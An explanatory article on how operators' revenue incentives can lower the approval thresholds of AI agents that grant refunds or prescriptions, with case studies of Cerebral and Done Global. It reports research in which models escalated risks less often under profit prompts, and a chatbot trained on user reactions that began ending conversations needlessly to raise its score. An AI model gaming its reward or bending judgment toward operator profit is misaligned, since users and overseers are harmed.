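# Commercial incentives and AI agents that approve what users request

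## Approval thresholds and how payment can move them

A gatekeeper is a person or system that must approve a request before someone gets what they ask for. Doctors are gatekeepers for prescription drugs, and customer-service staff for refunds. Companies have begun to give this role to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can hold a conversation, look up records, apply a policy and carry out an action. An agent's operator is the company that runs it, sets its rules and collects the revenue. The operator often earns more when its agent approves a request, because a patient who gets the prescription keeps paying for a subscription, or because a closed case earns a fee. The operator therefore has a reason to want a more lenient agent than users would choose for themselves.

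An agent holds gatekeeping authority when its approval takes effect without a human confirming it. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions online. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Matthew Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order, so they still held that authority. The company expected to drop that review soon.

Some refund agents already approve requests without a human. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an agent called Fin to other businesses. In the refund workflow on Fin's product page, the agent finds the order, runs code to check that the return window is still open, and asks the customer to describe or photograph the damage. If the damage looks real and the refund is below a limit set by the business ($100 in the example), Fin sends the money. Above that limit, it passes the request to a human, a step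 known as escalation. The return window and the $100 limit are fixed rules, but an agent can be strict or lenient when it judges the damage.

### Two kinds of error, and why the approval rate hides both

In a wrongful approval, the gatekeeper grants a request it should have refused, such as one for a stimulant from someone who does not have the condition it treats. In a wrongful refusal, the gatekeeper turns down or delays a request it should have approved, such as a routine refill of blood-pressure medication. Needless escalation also counts as wrongful refusal because the person has to wait.

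Gatekeepers seldom know for certain whether a request is appropriate. At best they can estimate the probability that it is. The approval threshold is the lowest probability at which they will approve a request. The approval rate is the share of requests they approve, which depends on both the threshold and who is asking.

Two imaginary clinics each approve 95 requests out of 100. The first renews long-standing prescriptions, and 95 of its requests have a 97% chance of being appropriate. It approves those and makes about 3 wrongful approvals. The second advertises to new patients who want a particular drug. Only 30 of its requests have a 97% chance of being appropriate, and another 65 have a 60% chance. It approves both groups and makes about 27 wrongful approvals at the same approval rate.

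Companies' own product tests can have the same gap. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents that earn commissions, discusses A/B tests, in which a company gives different groups of customers different versions of a product and compares the results. If the company counts only bookings, a message that steers a traveler to a worse match with a higher commission scores as well as one that leads to a better match.

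People do not always agree on which approvals are wrongful, and where they disagree, the number of errors counted depends partly on who is judging. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 return requests whose outcomes depend on ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused". They paired each request with ten simulated customers of differing personalities and tested four models on the resulting 400 scenarios. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. Human annotators who saw a sample of the same tasks also disagreed substantially.

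### The threshold that serves the user

Medicine has a standard way to set the bar. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, and the reasoning carries over to any request. Let p be the probability that the request is appropriate. Compared with a refusal, an appropriate approval brings the user a benefit B, and a wrongful approval brings a harm H. On average, then, approving is worth pB − (1 − p)H to the user, while refusing is worth zero. Approving is the better choice when

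p > H / (B + H).

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), so it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. The threshold can therefore be almost any probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

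Suppose B is $1,000 and H is $9,000 (these figures and those that follow are illustrative). The user's threshold is then 9,000/10,000, or 0.9. Of ten requests at exactly that threshold, nine bring $1,000 each and one costs $9,000, so users as a group break even.

B and H are the user's own valuations, so they vary from user to user. A user who minded the harm half as much would have a threshold of about 0.82. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that the thresholds doctors use in practice have typically differed greatly from those the classic model prescribes. A threshold other than 0.9 is therefore not enough to show that a gatekeeper has a financial motive.

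### The threshold that serves the operator

Now suppose that the operator earns R from each approval and nothing from a refusal. It receives none of B, and it bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or compensation. An approval is worth R − (1 − p)sH to the operator, so it gains from approving whenever

p > 1 − R / (sH).

If s is 5%, the operator's share of a $9,000 harm is $450. Say that it charges $30 a month and that an approval keeps the subscriber paying for some extra months:

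| Extra months the subscriber stays | Revenue per approval (R) | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | $45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | $90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | $270 | 0.40 |
| 15 | $450 | 0 |

Suppose a request is as likely to be wrong as right, and nine months of the user's payments are at stake. Approving it costs the user $4,000 on average. The operator collects $270 and expects to pay $225 for its share of the harm, so it gains $45. With fifteen months at stake, it is profitable for the operator to approve everyone.

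In the top row, where an approval is worth only one more month of payment, the operator is instead slightly stricter than the user would like, because it carries some of the harm and gets none of the benefit. Earning money from approvals does not automatically make a gatekeeper lax, and in this example the operator becomes more lenient than the user would like only once R passes $45.

The share s matters as much as R. The operator with nine months at stake would have to bear 30% of the harm, instead of 5%, for its threshold to return to 0.9. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, gives some reason to expect s to be small in practice. It observes that the public typically bears the harm from practices such as deceptive product claims, and that the organizations deploying the models may be held responsible only when a court finds them liable.

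Saving on staff has the same effect on the threshold as earning revenue. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the best threshold for an agent that can act on its own judgment or escalate to a human. The agent should act when its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a human's time to the cost of a mistake. This is the operator's formula with the saved labor in place of R. An operator that counts only its own share of the cost of each mistake will have its agent escalate too rarely.

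The model omits much, including reputation and professional duty. News of wrongful approvals may drive some customers away, but a reputation for saying yes may attract others. Professional duty can lead a doctor to refuse a request that would have paid. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers owe a comparable duty of loyalty to users who come to rely on their systems, and that letting engagement or retention figures shape a system can create a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational agents currently have no such duty, and that an agent with one might refuse some requests.

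The threshold also doesn't account for whether the user is honest. The estimate of p depends heavily on what the user tells the agent, and someone who knows which symptoms qualify for a prescription can raise it. An operator whose questionnaire is easy to game could keep a nominal threshold of 0.9 and still approve much weaker requests.

### What the operator charges for

Both the size and the sign of R depend on the revenue model. Under a subscription, an approval earns money through retention, meaning how long customers keep paying or coming back, so R is the difference between what approved and refused customers go on to pay. The telehealth company Cerebral tracked this link between approval and retention in its own data.

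A fee per transaction gives the operator a more immediate incentive to approve requests, at least if it charges only for completed refills or sales. If it charges for the consultation whatever the outcome, it earns the same that day from a refusal, and its only remaining incentive to approve is to keep the customer coming back.

Some vendors charge a fee per resolved case. Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution and nothing for an ordinary escalation, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A refusal that the customer accepts earns Intercom the same fee as a refund. The fee therefore rewards closing a case over handing it to a human, and it favors approval only to the extent that approving requests closes cases more easily. The retailer that uses the agent has different interests because it pays for the refund and hopes to keep the customer.

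Paying the operator a share of savings reverses the incentive. If an insurer, for example, pays the operator a portion of whatever it did not have to spend, the operator earns money from refusals. With the same B and H, if the operator bears 5% of the cost of both kinds of error and earns $25 per refusal, its threshold rises to 0.95. At $50 per refusal, it would approve a request only if it were certain that approval was correct, and it would wrongly refuse many others.

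### Four routes from revenue to decisions

An operator's incentive can influence an agent only if it reaches the agent, most directly through what the operator writes. This includes fixed rules, such as Fin's $100 limit, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The prompt can affect approvals without mentioning them. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous safety or compliance warning that an in-house expert had played down. In some runs, the prompt included a short paragraph that made profitability the primary objective but also warned against missing material risks. With that paragraph, the models accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of runs, down from 74.4%.

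The profit prompt shifted two of the eight models by more than 15 points and hardly moved three. When the danger was unambiguous, every model escalated regardless of the prompt. In a follow-up on four models, telling them to maximize growth or efficiency had about the same effect as telling them to maximize profit, and a safety objective had almost none. The models also rated identical hazards as less severe under the profit prompt, which suggests that such a prompt can change the estimates behind a decision as well as the threshold. However, these models were reporting to a board, with no customer asking them for anything, so applying the results to requests for refunds or prescriptions takes some inference. In a set of healthcare scenarios, the shift was 5.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance in that sample.

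Even an agent's manner can affect how many requests it denies. Agents with a "very helpful" persona denied the fewest of the return requests that Borkakoty and colleagues wrote, and agents with a "direct" persona denied the most. The return policy was the same for every persona, and the pattern held in all four models.

Operators can also tune the model against a business metric. VentureBeat reported that Intercom trained a model for Fin, called Apex 1.0, by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good outcomes) based on whether real customer issues were resolved. In Intercom's benchmarks, it resolved 73.1% of issues, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Since Intercom's fee depends on resolutions, it trains the model on nearly the same measure that determines its revenue. This is not evidence that Apex grants more refunds. Intercom also trained the model to recognize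 whether a problem is solved or the customer is still frustrated. For the newer Apex 2.0, Fin's model page reports the gain in confirmed resolutions, which exclude customers who stopped replying.

Training on user ratings is a less deliberate way to move the approval threshold, because the operator may never mention money or approvals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot, already in public use, whose developers trained it to attract "Love" reactions. It got more of them, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. The most aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, apparently because that raised its score. The experiment did not test decisions about requests such as drugs or refunds. But users are presumably less likely to give a "Love" reaction after a refusal, so an agent trained on such ratings to approve or deny requests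 would be rewarded less for refusing.

Finally, competition can favor lenient agents even if no operator deliberately lowers its approval threshold. This happens if patients move to clinics that approve more requests, or client firms pick the vendor whose agent closes the most cases. There is less evidence for this route, and most of it is indirect. As an example of what vendors compete on, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* centers its pitch on resolution rate and claims that the company wins most contests against rivals such as Decagon and Sierra. A business that chooses a vendor by resolution rate learns little about how many of the resolutions were appropriate.

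### Three explanations for a rise in approvals

If a company installs an AI agent and approvals go up, one explanation is that the company lowered its approval threshold to increase revenue. In that case, its targets, prompts or staff bonuses should show signs of this. Approvals should also rise most where they bring in the most revenue, and fall again after a change in who pays.

A second possibility is that training made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The operator may have wanted to keep the old approval threshold but failed to. If the model is sycophantic, it should approve more often the more a user insists, and it should also give in where nobody profits from an approval.

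Approvals may also rise because the earlier threshold was too high. Human gatekeepers wrongly refuse some requests, and an agent that corrects those errors will approve more. In that case, the extra approvals should be mostly sound, which in the worked example means at least 90% likely to be appropriate.

A clinic that cut its approval threshold from 0.97 to 0.9 purely to keep subscribers would have acted for the money and still left its patients better off. Proving the motive therefore doesn't establish whether users were worse off. A good result so far isn't much reassurance either, because the clinic could keep lowering the threshold for the same reason, even to 0.4.

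Approvals can also shift when one model replaces another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a prediction had to be before each of eight models would usually act on it without escalating, in tasks with no revenue at stake. The figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy, which lowers their effective threshold. An agent that overstates p by 0.1 and applies a threshold of 0.9 actually approves at 0.8, the same as the operator with three months of fees at stake. Prompts can correct some of this, though the operator chooses which costs they state. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini what a mistake cost relative to an escalation and gave it more room to reason, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

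To distinguish a change in the threshold from a change in who is asking, researchers need to give the gatekeeper the same requests before and after the payment changes. In medicine they can use test patients, who are researchers or actors posing as patients with a scripted case. They can measure wrongful refusals with cases that warrant the drug and wrongful approvals with cases that don't.

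## Cerebral: targets for how many visits ended in a prescription

Cerebral sells mental health care online across the United States. In November 2024 it signed a non-prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors who had investigated its prescribing of stimulants such as Adderall. The agreement (Department of Justice, 2024) includes a statement of facts that Cerebral accepted as true and may not publicly contradict. Nurse practitioners and doctors, rather than software, decided whether to prescribe, but the statement describes how the company set targets for approvals, what it did to reach them and which efforts worked.

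The statement identifies the two main executives only by job title. Kyle Robertson was chief executive until May 2022, when David Mou, the chief medical officer, replaced him. The company made the admissions itself, and no court has tested them.

### Flat fees for clinicians, monthly fees for Cerebral

Patients paid a monthly subscription for therapy, medication management or both. Cerebral charged them automatically until they canceled, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Patients on a medication plan had a 30-minute first visit online, then follow-ups in 15-minute blocks. Most of the clinicians were independent contractors, and Cerebral generally paid them $35 to $45 a visit.

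For most drugs, clinicians therefore earned the same from a first visit whether or not they wrote a prescription, apart from pay for any follow-up visits the prescription might lead to. Stimulants for ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) were an exception, because clinicians received a small extra payment for prescribing one. Robertson believed that higher prescription rates went with higher retention, so each approval was worth something to Cerebral (the R of the earlier formula) but usually almost nothing to the clinician. If management wanted more approvals, it had to find ways to pass its own incentive on to clinicians.

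Cerebral also had investors to satisfy. It closed a $300 million funding round in December 2021, less than two years after its launch, according to Wilson Sonsini (2021), the law firm that advised it. Management ran the company by numerical targets, assigning each one to named employees and checking it every month. Robertson put two prescribing metrics in the top tier of targets and used them to judge those employees' performance and potential pay.

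### The share of first visits that ended in a prescription

The first metric was the percentage of patients on medication plans who received a prescription, for any drug, at their first visit. Like other approval rates, it did not account for whether approval was warranted. Cerebral divided by all first visits on those plans, whatever the patient's condition.

In May 2021 Robertson learned that the rate had slipped from about 95% in January to 91% in March. He ordered the company to get it back to 95% and called this its "HIGHEST PRIORITY". Some of Cerebral's leaders knew that no medical or scientific benchmark supported 95%, and that the metric could lead clinicians to prescribe drugs that patients didn't need. A first visit that ended without a prescription counted against the target, but Mou told two colleagues in July that there were good reasons to end one that way. The patient might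 not be ready for medication, might want time to think, or might be seeking drugs to misuse.

The same month, Mou and three clinical managers called 45 clinicians to ask why their rates were high or low. Notes prepared for the calls included each clinician's rank and an optimal rate of 90–95%, with the caveat that it was "not supposed to be 100%". The rate kept falling anyway, to about 83% in December.

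Managers discussed stronger measures in January 2022 and adopted several over the next few months. They added each clinician's prescription rate to a monthly email, but removed it after one month. They told supervisors to speak to any clinician who had left more than 20% of patients without a prescription after the first visit, and ask whether there was a valid clinical reason. Supervisors were also to issue disciplinary flags or strikes "when appropriate". The company-wide figure was about 17%, so clinicians who prescribed only slightly less often than average would have qualified for one of these conversations. Supervisors could also earn a bonus that increased with the prescription rate of the clinicians under them.

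None of these measures raised the share of visits that ended in a prescription. Some clinicians complained, and a few asked whether the metric amounted to "pill pushing", and managers reduced the pressure. Only two supervisors received the bonus, $1,500 each, and in May 2022 Cerebral reissued the money on other grounds.

The pressure may still have had an effect, since the rate had been falling for most of a year and might have fallen further without it. The drop from 95% to 83% also doesn't show that clinicians had become stricter, because the mix of people asking for help had probably changed too. Cerebral launched its ADHD service in February 2021 and was taking on new patients quickly.

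In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2022), a Cerebral spokesman said that the 95% figure covered only patients whose diagnosis warranted a drug as the first treatment. Cerebral later admitted facts that contradict this. The metric started out covering every patient on a medication plan, and managers talked about refining it but never did while Robertson was in charge.

### Stimulants for patients with ADHD

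The second metric came from a retention analysis that Cerebral did in October 2021. Among patients whose only diagnosis was ADHD, retention was about 5–8% higher for those prescribed a controlled substance than for those taking a non-controlled ADHD drug. Robertson called the difference "very significant" and argued that stimulants were the first-line treatment, the one clinicians normally try first.

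The comparison was not an experiment. People who had come to Cerebral for a stimulant may have left when they got something else. Retention can also be high because a drug is hard to give up, rather than because it works well.

The gain per patient was small, too. If it meant that patients stayed 5–8% longer, someone who would otherwise have paid an illustrative $30 a month for ten months would bring in another $15 to $24. In the earlier worked example, an operator that earned so little from an approval would be stricter than its users wanted. But once managers turn a small average gain into a target, employees have a reason to meet the target even if each extra prescription earns the company very little.

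In November 2021, 52.7% of the 2,128 patients in this group had a stimulant prescription. Managers drew up a plan to reach 70% within two months of rollout and eventually "near 100%". Among November's patients, reaching 70% would have meant prescribing stimulants to about 370 more people, and reaching 100% would have meant about 1,000 more. Robertson gave Mou the job of reaching 100%.

A former vice president, Matthew Truebe, had described much the same goal in an April 2022 lawsuit. According to MobiHealthNews' *Former Cerebral VP alleges unsafe prescribing practices in lawsuit*, he alleged that the chief medical officer wanted stimulants prescribed to 100% of ADHD patients after the company saw that these patients stayed longer. Cerebral called his allegations false. Its later admission largely supports his claim about the goal, though the target it admitted to excluded patients with other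 conditions.

To pursue this goal, Cerebral for a time emailed clinicians every two weeks about their "ADHD quality care metrics", listing patients who had ADHD and no other condition but were not prescribed a stimulant. It asked the clinicians to review those patients' charts and, at the next visit, consider either switching the patient to a first-line drug or amending the diagnostic codes so that the record would "more accurately reflect and justify" the existing treatment. Between December 2021 and February 2022, Cerebral sent these emails to more than 500 clinicians and flagged more than 1,700 charts.

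In February, managers looked at one month's results. Clinicians had acted on 30% of 800 flagged patients, which managers took to mean that 240 people had received prescriptions they would not otherwise have had.

That figure is probably somewhat too high. Some of the 240 patients might have changed drugs anyway, and managers had no comparison group of patients whose charts they left alone. Clinicians could also have responded to a flag by amending the diagnosis. Even so, 240 extra prescriptions among November's 2,128 patients would have raised the metric by about 11 percentage points in a month, while the first-visit campaign produced no gain. The Department of Justice's statement describes no clinical review of whether those prescriptions were appropriate.

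### Payments that depended on a prescription

Cerebral also paid clinicians an extra $10 each time they prescribed or refilled a stimulant for ADHD. The payment was for a required safety check, in which the clinician looks the patient up in a state database of earlier prescriptions before prescribing a controlled substance. The database can reveal someone who is getting the same drug from several doctors. The $10 added 22–29% to the $35 to $45 that clinicians were paid for a visit.

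Until May 2022, Cerebral paid for these checks only when the patient had ADHD. Mou and other leaders recognized that outsiders could see the payments as an incentive to diagnose the condition. Cerebral also tied the payment to the prescription, so a clinician who ran the check, found a problem and refused to prescribe would apparently have earned nothing for the check.

Nurses who covered for absent clinicians had a more direct incentive. They received $10 for each prescription of an ordinary drug and $25 for each prescription of a controlled substance. A third scheme offered $900 to nurse practitioners who obtained a federal license to prescribe controlled substances and then completed roughly 100 to 300 first appointments with people who reported having ADHD, but few if any qualified.

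### Why the emails worked when the targets did not

Part of the difference between the two campaigns is that a first visit happens only once. If it ended without a prescription, it counted against the metric permanently, and managers could only hope for a different decision about the next patient. But a patient without a stimulant could still get one at the next visit.

The two campaigns also made different demands on clinicians. To raise a personal prescribing rate from 80% to 95%, clinicians had to give drugs to patients they would not otherwise have prescribed them to, and they would have known they were doing it to raise the rate. The emails named a patient who already had a diagnosis and pointed to the treatment generally suggested for it, so doing nothing now seemed to need a reason. Clinicians who resented a prescribing quota had less to object to in a message about quality of care.

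Money probably helped too, since supervisors received the bonuses for first-visit prescriptions and clinicians received the $10 for prescribing a stimulant. Cerebral didn't test these explanations separately, for example by sending the emails to a random half of its clinicians, so how much each one mattered is a matter of judgment. The existing diagnosis seems the most important, because it gave clinicians a medical reason to do what the company wanted.

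Both kinds of pressure become easier to apply if the gatekeeper is an AI agent. Cerebral's general targets depended on people who could argue, ignore the targets or quit, and managers retreated when enough clinicians objected. An operator that writes a similar target into a system prompt faces no such pushback. The effect would still vary by model, as it did with the profit prompt in So's experiment, but an operator can test different wordings until one works.

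Chart-flagging would be even easier to automate. An operator could have its agent reconsider every refusal but no approvals. Cerebral's emails were one-sided in this way, and the statement describes no similar effort to find patients who had been prescribed a stimulant and perhaps shouldn't have been.

A one-sided review raises approvals even if the approval threshold never moves, because a gatekeeper's judgment of the same case varies from one look to the next. Suppose an agent approves 90% of appropriate requests and 10% of inappropriate ones, and that a second look is independent of the first:

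| Looks at each refused request | Appropriate requests approved | Inappropriate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% |
| Two | 99% | 19% |
| Three | 99.9% | 27% |

The second look removes 90% of wrongful refusals but nearly doubles the chance that an inappropriate request gets through. With the earlier figures of $1,000 for benefit and $9,000 for harm, users are better off only if more than 90% of all requests are appropriate. In practice a model's second answer would resemble its first, so the effect would be smaller, but the operator could repeat the process at almost no cost.

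Some of Cerebral's patients sought prescriptions from more than one of its clinicians. Before 2022, a patient whose clinician refused a controlled substance could ask for a different clinician, and managers were warned that patients were doing this to find someone more lenient. Other patients held several accounts. Employees knew of more than 2,000 duplicate patient addresses, and one employee warned that people were using duplicate accounts to get "numerous prescriptions" from clinicians who could not see each other's treatment plans. At least one patient whom Cerebral had already flagged for misusing stimulants got them from more than one of its clinicians. The company did not fully address either problem until at least early 2022.

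### Management's case

Management had a medical argument for the second metric, and prosecutors accepted its premise. The statement of facts describes a stimulant as the treatment generally suggested first for most adults who have ADHD and no other condition. If so, 52.7% looks low, and many of the other thousand patients may have been on a second-best drug. Cerebral also cited, in a 2026 announcement, a federal estimate that about 36.5% of US adults diagnosed with ADHD receive no formal treatment. On this view, the earlier bar for prescribing stimulants was too high, and the emails were correcting wrongful refusals.

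Mou defended the results in a June 2022 interview for CBS News' *Former Cerebral employees say company's practices put patients at risk*. "Do the patients get better? They do," he said, pointing out that people elsewhere often waited months for care. The company said it had reduced suicidal thinking in half of the patients it studied. Insurance Journal reported that some patients said Cerebral's quick appointments and mailed prescriptions had greatly improved their lives.

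The argument for stimulants holds only if the patient has ADHD. In August 2021, some Cerebral clinicians reported seeing many patients whose ADHD was questionable. They said they were "solely dependent on what the patient is telling us", and that some people who only wanted a stimulant became very angry when they didn't get one. If nearly everyone with the diagnosis gets the drug, the diagnosis is in effect the decision to approve it. If one diagnosis in five were mistaken and every diagnosed patient got a stimulant, at least one prescription in five would be wrongly approved.

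How Cerebral chose its targets also counts against the medical explanation. Its clinical advisory board included several experts in psychology and psychiatry, but the company consulted none of them before starting either campaign. A finding about retention prompted the stimulant campaign, and managers judged the emails by how many prescriptions followed, with no reported check on whether symptoms improved. The medical explanation doesn't apply to the first metric, because that metric counted patients with no diagnosis that called for a drug.

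Mou's claims about outcomes are hard to assess, since CBS reported no comparison group. CBS also obtained an internal log in which staff recorded nearly 1,200 cases of unresponsive prescribers over 11 months. One patient told CBS that she developed a rash on a new medication, couldn't reach her prescriber and ended up in an emergency room. Cerebral apologized to her and said the clinician had not followed procedures. A company that approves quickly relies on follow-up to catch its mistakes, and judging by the log, Cerebral's follow-up was often poor.

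Cerebral admitted that it used both metrics to increase prescriptions so as to raise retention and thereby revenue. The number of wrongful approvals is much less clear. In the Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) spoke of harm from "unnecessary or overprescribing" of ADHD drugs, but neither that announcement nor the statement of facts contains a count. Some of the 240 patients may well have been better off.

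### What stopped the practice

Clinicians had been raising concerns since at least August 2021, but neither campaign stopped. Pressure on Cerebral grew after Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2022 that many of the company's nurse practitioners feared it was overprescribing. Later that spring, the DEA interviewed at least two employees, and Truepill, Cerebral's preferred online pharmacy, stopped filling its prescriptions for controlled substances.

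Several of Cerebral's leaders also wrote to Robertson in March. They blamed a "growth at all costs" mentality and complained that clinical quality and ethics were "not factored into decisions". Their message was partly about the press coverage, which they expected to drive away insurers, partners and staff. Cerebral hired a chief compliance officer the same month.

In early May Cerebral stopped writing new prescriptions for ADHD drugs, and days later it disclosed a grand jury subpoena. On May 16 Robertson announced that the company would stop prescribing most controlled substances, from May 20 for new patients and from October 15 for existing ones. Olsen reported in *Cerebral to stop prescribing most controlled substances* that the company attributed the decision to its clinical and regulatory teams. In a memo to clinicians, Mou cited the possible end of the pandemic waiver that let them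 prescribe such drugs online. The board removed Robertson on May 18, and Cerebral dropped the first-visit metric that month.

Robertson blamed the directors, telling them that they had repeatedly pressed him to find more revenue and seemed "dead set" on continuing to prescribe controlled substances. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Ousted Cerebral CEO may sue company, accuses management of scapegoating* describes a letter in which he wrote that investors had urged him to "sell more stimulants". The company replied that the board focused on patients' outcomes and pointed to Mou's plan to end almost all such prescriptions. Robertson had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, and the statement of facts does not cover what directors asked of him.

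Cerebral stopped the wrongful approvals by withdrawing a whole class of drugs, but it also had to refuse patients who needed those drugs. It kept renewing existing patients' prescriptions until it could transfer those patients to other providers or switch them to a non-controlled drug.

### The penalty and what followed

Under the agreement Cerebral forfeited $3,652,000, the proceeds that prosecutors attributed to the increase in ADHD revenue from patients with stimulant prescriptions. Prosecutors added a fine of $2,922,000, calculated from the same proceeds with a 20% discount for cooperation. Cerebral said it couldn't pay the fine, so they deferred it for the agreement's 30-month term and will waive it at the end unless the company's finances have materially improved. They saw no need for an independent monitor, partly because Cerebral had agreed not to prescribe controlled substances.

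The forfeiture and the fine both depend on what Cerebral earned, and neither includes an estimate of harm to patients. The forfeiture only takes back the gain, so a company that expected no other penalty would still profit from the practice whenever it wasn't caught. With the fine, the total is 1.8 times the gain, which deters only a company that thinks its chance of being caught is above about 56%. Cerebral also lost its stimulant business and its chief executive, which may well have cost it more than the penalty.

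In a separate case, the company agreed to pay a larger sum, over $7 million, to settle FTC allegations that it had disclosed patients' health data for advertising and misled customers about how easily they could cancel, Healthcare Dive reported. Making it hard to cancel is another way to increase retention, and it doesn't depend on prescribing. Robertson is also a defendant in that case, which the FTC still listed as pending in September 2026.

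Cerebral's executives have so far fared better than those of its competitor Done Global. A federal jury convicted two Done Global executives in late 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Done Global Telehealth Prosecution Signals Expanded Criminal Risk* (2026). Mou stepped down as Cerebral's chief executive in early 2025 but stayed on as chief medical officer, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Cerebral CEO exits*. He held that post when Robertson assigned him both prescribing targets.

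Cerebral bought Resilience Lab in August 2025 and raised $25 million the next month, according to HIStalk Practice's *News 9/15/25* (2025). In March 2026 it announced the purchase of Inflow, an app that teaches people to manage ADHD through behavioral exercises. Prosecutors have until about May 2027 to decide whether Cerebral can now afford the fine.

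## Done Global: subscriptions, automatic refills and criminal convictions

Done Global, a San Francisco company founded in 2020, charged a monthly fee for online ADHD treatment. More than 100,000 patients got Adderall prescriptions through it, as Winkler (2025) reported in *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case*. Whereas Cerebral had tried to persuade its clinicians with targets and emails, Done paid its clinicians by the prescription and removed most of their chances to refuse one. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances. In July 2026 a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and him to two.

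Ruthia He had been a product designer at Facebook. In *ADHD Undone*, a 2026 podcast series for psychiatrists, Newsome traces the idea for Done to the real problem that getting ADHD medication took insurance, an appointment and time off work. The pandemic waiver that let Cerebral prescribe stimulants online also made Done's business possible.

Cerebral admitted its conduct, but Ruthia He and Brody contested the charges at a trial that lasted nearly two months. Most of the publicly known details come from prosecutors' summaries of the evidence, and the guilty verdicts on seven counts don't confirm everything in those summaries.

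The official totals also changed. After the verdict, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025), from the IRS, the US tax agency and one of the investigators, described a $100 million scheme involving more than 40 million pills, with about $14 million paid by insurers. By sentencing, the figures in the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) were $90 million, 37 million pills and $12.3 million. The later announcement doesn't explain the reduction, and one official quoted in it still refers to over 40 million pills. The pill counts don't measure wrongful approvals, because they don't separate patients who had ADHD from those who didn't.

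### From the advertisement to the refill

Done influenced approvals before patients met a clinician. It spent more than $40 million on social media advertising, some of which, prosecutors said, led people to mistake the inattentiveness of aging or of working from home for ADHD. It also paid for search advertisements aimed at people who wanted Adderall without a legal prescription. Such advertising makes the average request less likely to be appropriate, so clinicians who kept to the same threshold would have had to refuse more people. Done's one-minute online pre-screen was unlikely to filter many of them out. In a later episode, Newsome notes that its six questions emphasize things most people struggle with at times, such as putting off tasks that need a lot of thought.

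Patients then paid a subscription of $79 a month, according to Maxwell (2026) in *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine*. Done had roughly 100,000 patients and had spent about $400 on advertising for each, so it needed about five months of fees to earn that back. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* that Done also offered few treatments other than stimulants. A patient who didn't get a stimulant would therefore have had little reason to keep paying. A refusal probably cost Done the whole subscription, whereas Cerebral's retention rates for stimulants and other ADHD drugs differed little.

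In the earlier worked example, the operator's threshold fell to zero once an approval earned it $450. Six months of Done's fees come to $474, and its actual revenue averaged roughly $1,000 per patient.

The first visit lasted no more than 30 minutes, at most half the length of a typical psychiatric examination. Brody encouraged clinicians to disregard the criteria in the DSM-5, the standard American manual for diagnosing mental disorders. According to the charges, Done also limited the information that prescribers could see. A short visit leaves the clinician with a less reliable estimate of whether the patient has ADHD, though it doesn't by itself lower the approval threshold. A careful clinician might book a second visit or refuse for now. But Done didn't pay for second visits, and it offered second opinions to patients who complained that a clinician had denied them Adderall. Like Cerebral's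 chart reviews, these second opinions could turn a refusal into an approval.

Done offered patients automatic refills after their first prescription. Adderall is a Schedule II drug, meaning it has a high potential for abuse, and US rules prohibit refills of such drugs. Each new supply needs a new prescription, which gives the prescriber a regular opportunity to notice that something has changed. Done's patients could choose to have the platform generate a monthly message asking for more medication. A prescriber then signed a new prescription based on that message, without contacting the patient. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers kept authorizing the drug for patients in involuntary psychiatric care and for some who had died.

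A prescriber who checks nothing cannot tell a good request from a bad one, so every refill request is approved. The errors also build up. Suppose that 90% of patients should have the drug at the start, and that each month it becomes unsuitable for 1% of those it still suits. If everyone stays subscribed and nobody checks, the share of appropriate prescriptions falls to about 80% after one year and 71% after two. Regular follow-up would catch many of these cases, even if the first diagnosis was quick.

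A clinician who did notice a problem could still have discharged the patient, meaning ended the treatment. Done prohibited that too.

### Pay for clinicians, and the warnings they gave

Done's pay scheme discouraged clinicians from seeing patients again. Ruthia He had written that the aim was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up". According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company arrested* (2024), which summarizes the charges, Done paid prescribers solely by how many patients received prescriptions, and paid nothing for medical visits or other care after the first consultation. Evidence at trial showed that some prescribers earned up to $60,000 a month for signing a prescription every 30 seconds. Cerebral paid $45 a visit, so a clinician there would have needed more than 1,300 visits a month to earn as much.

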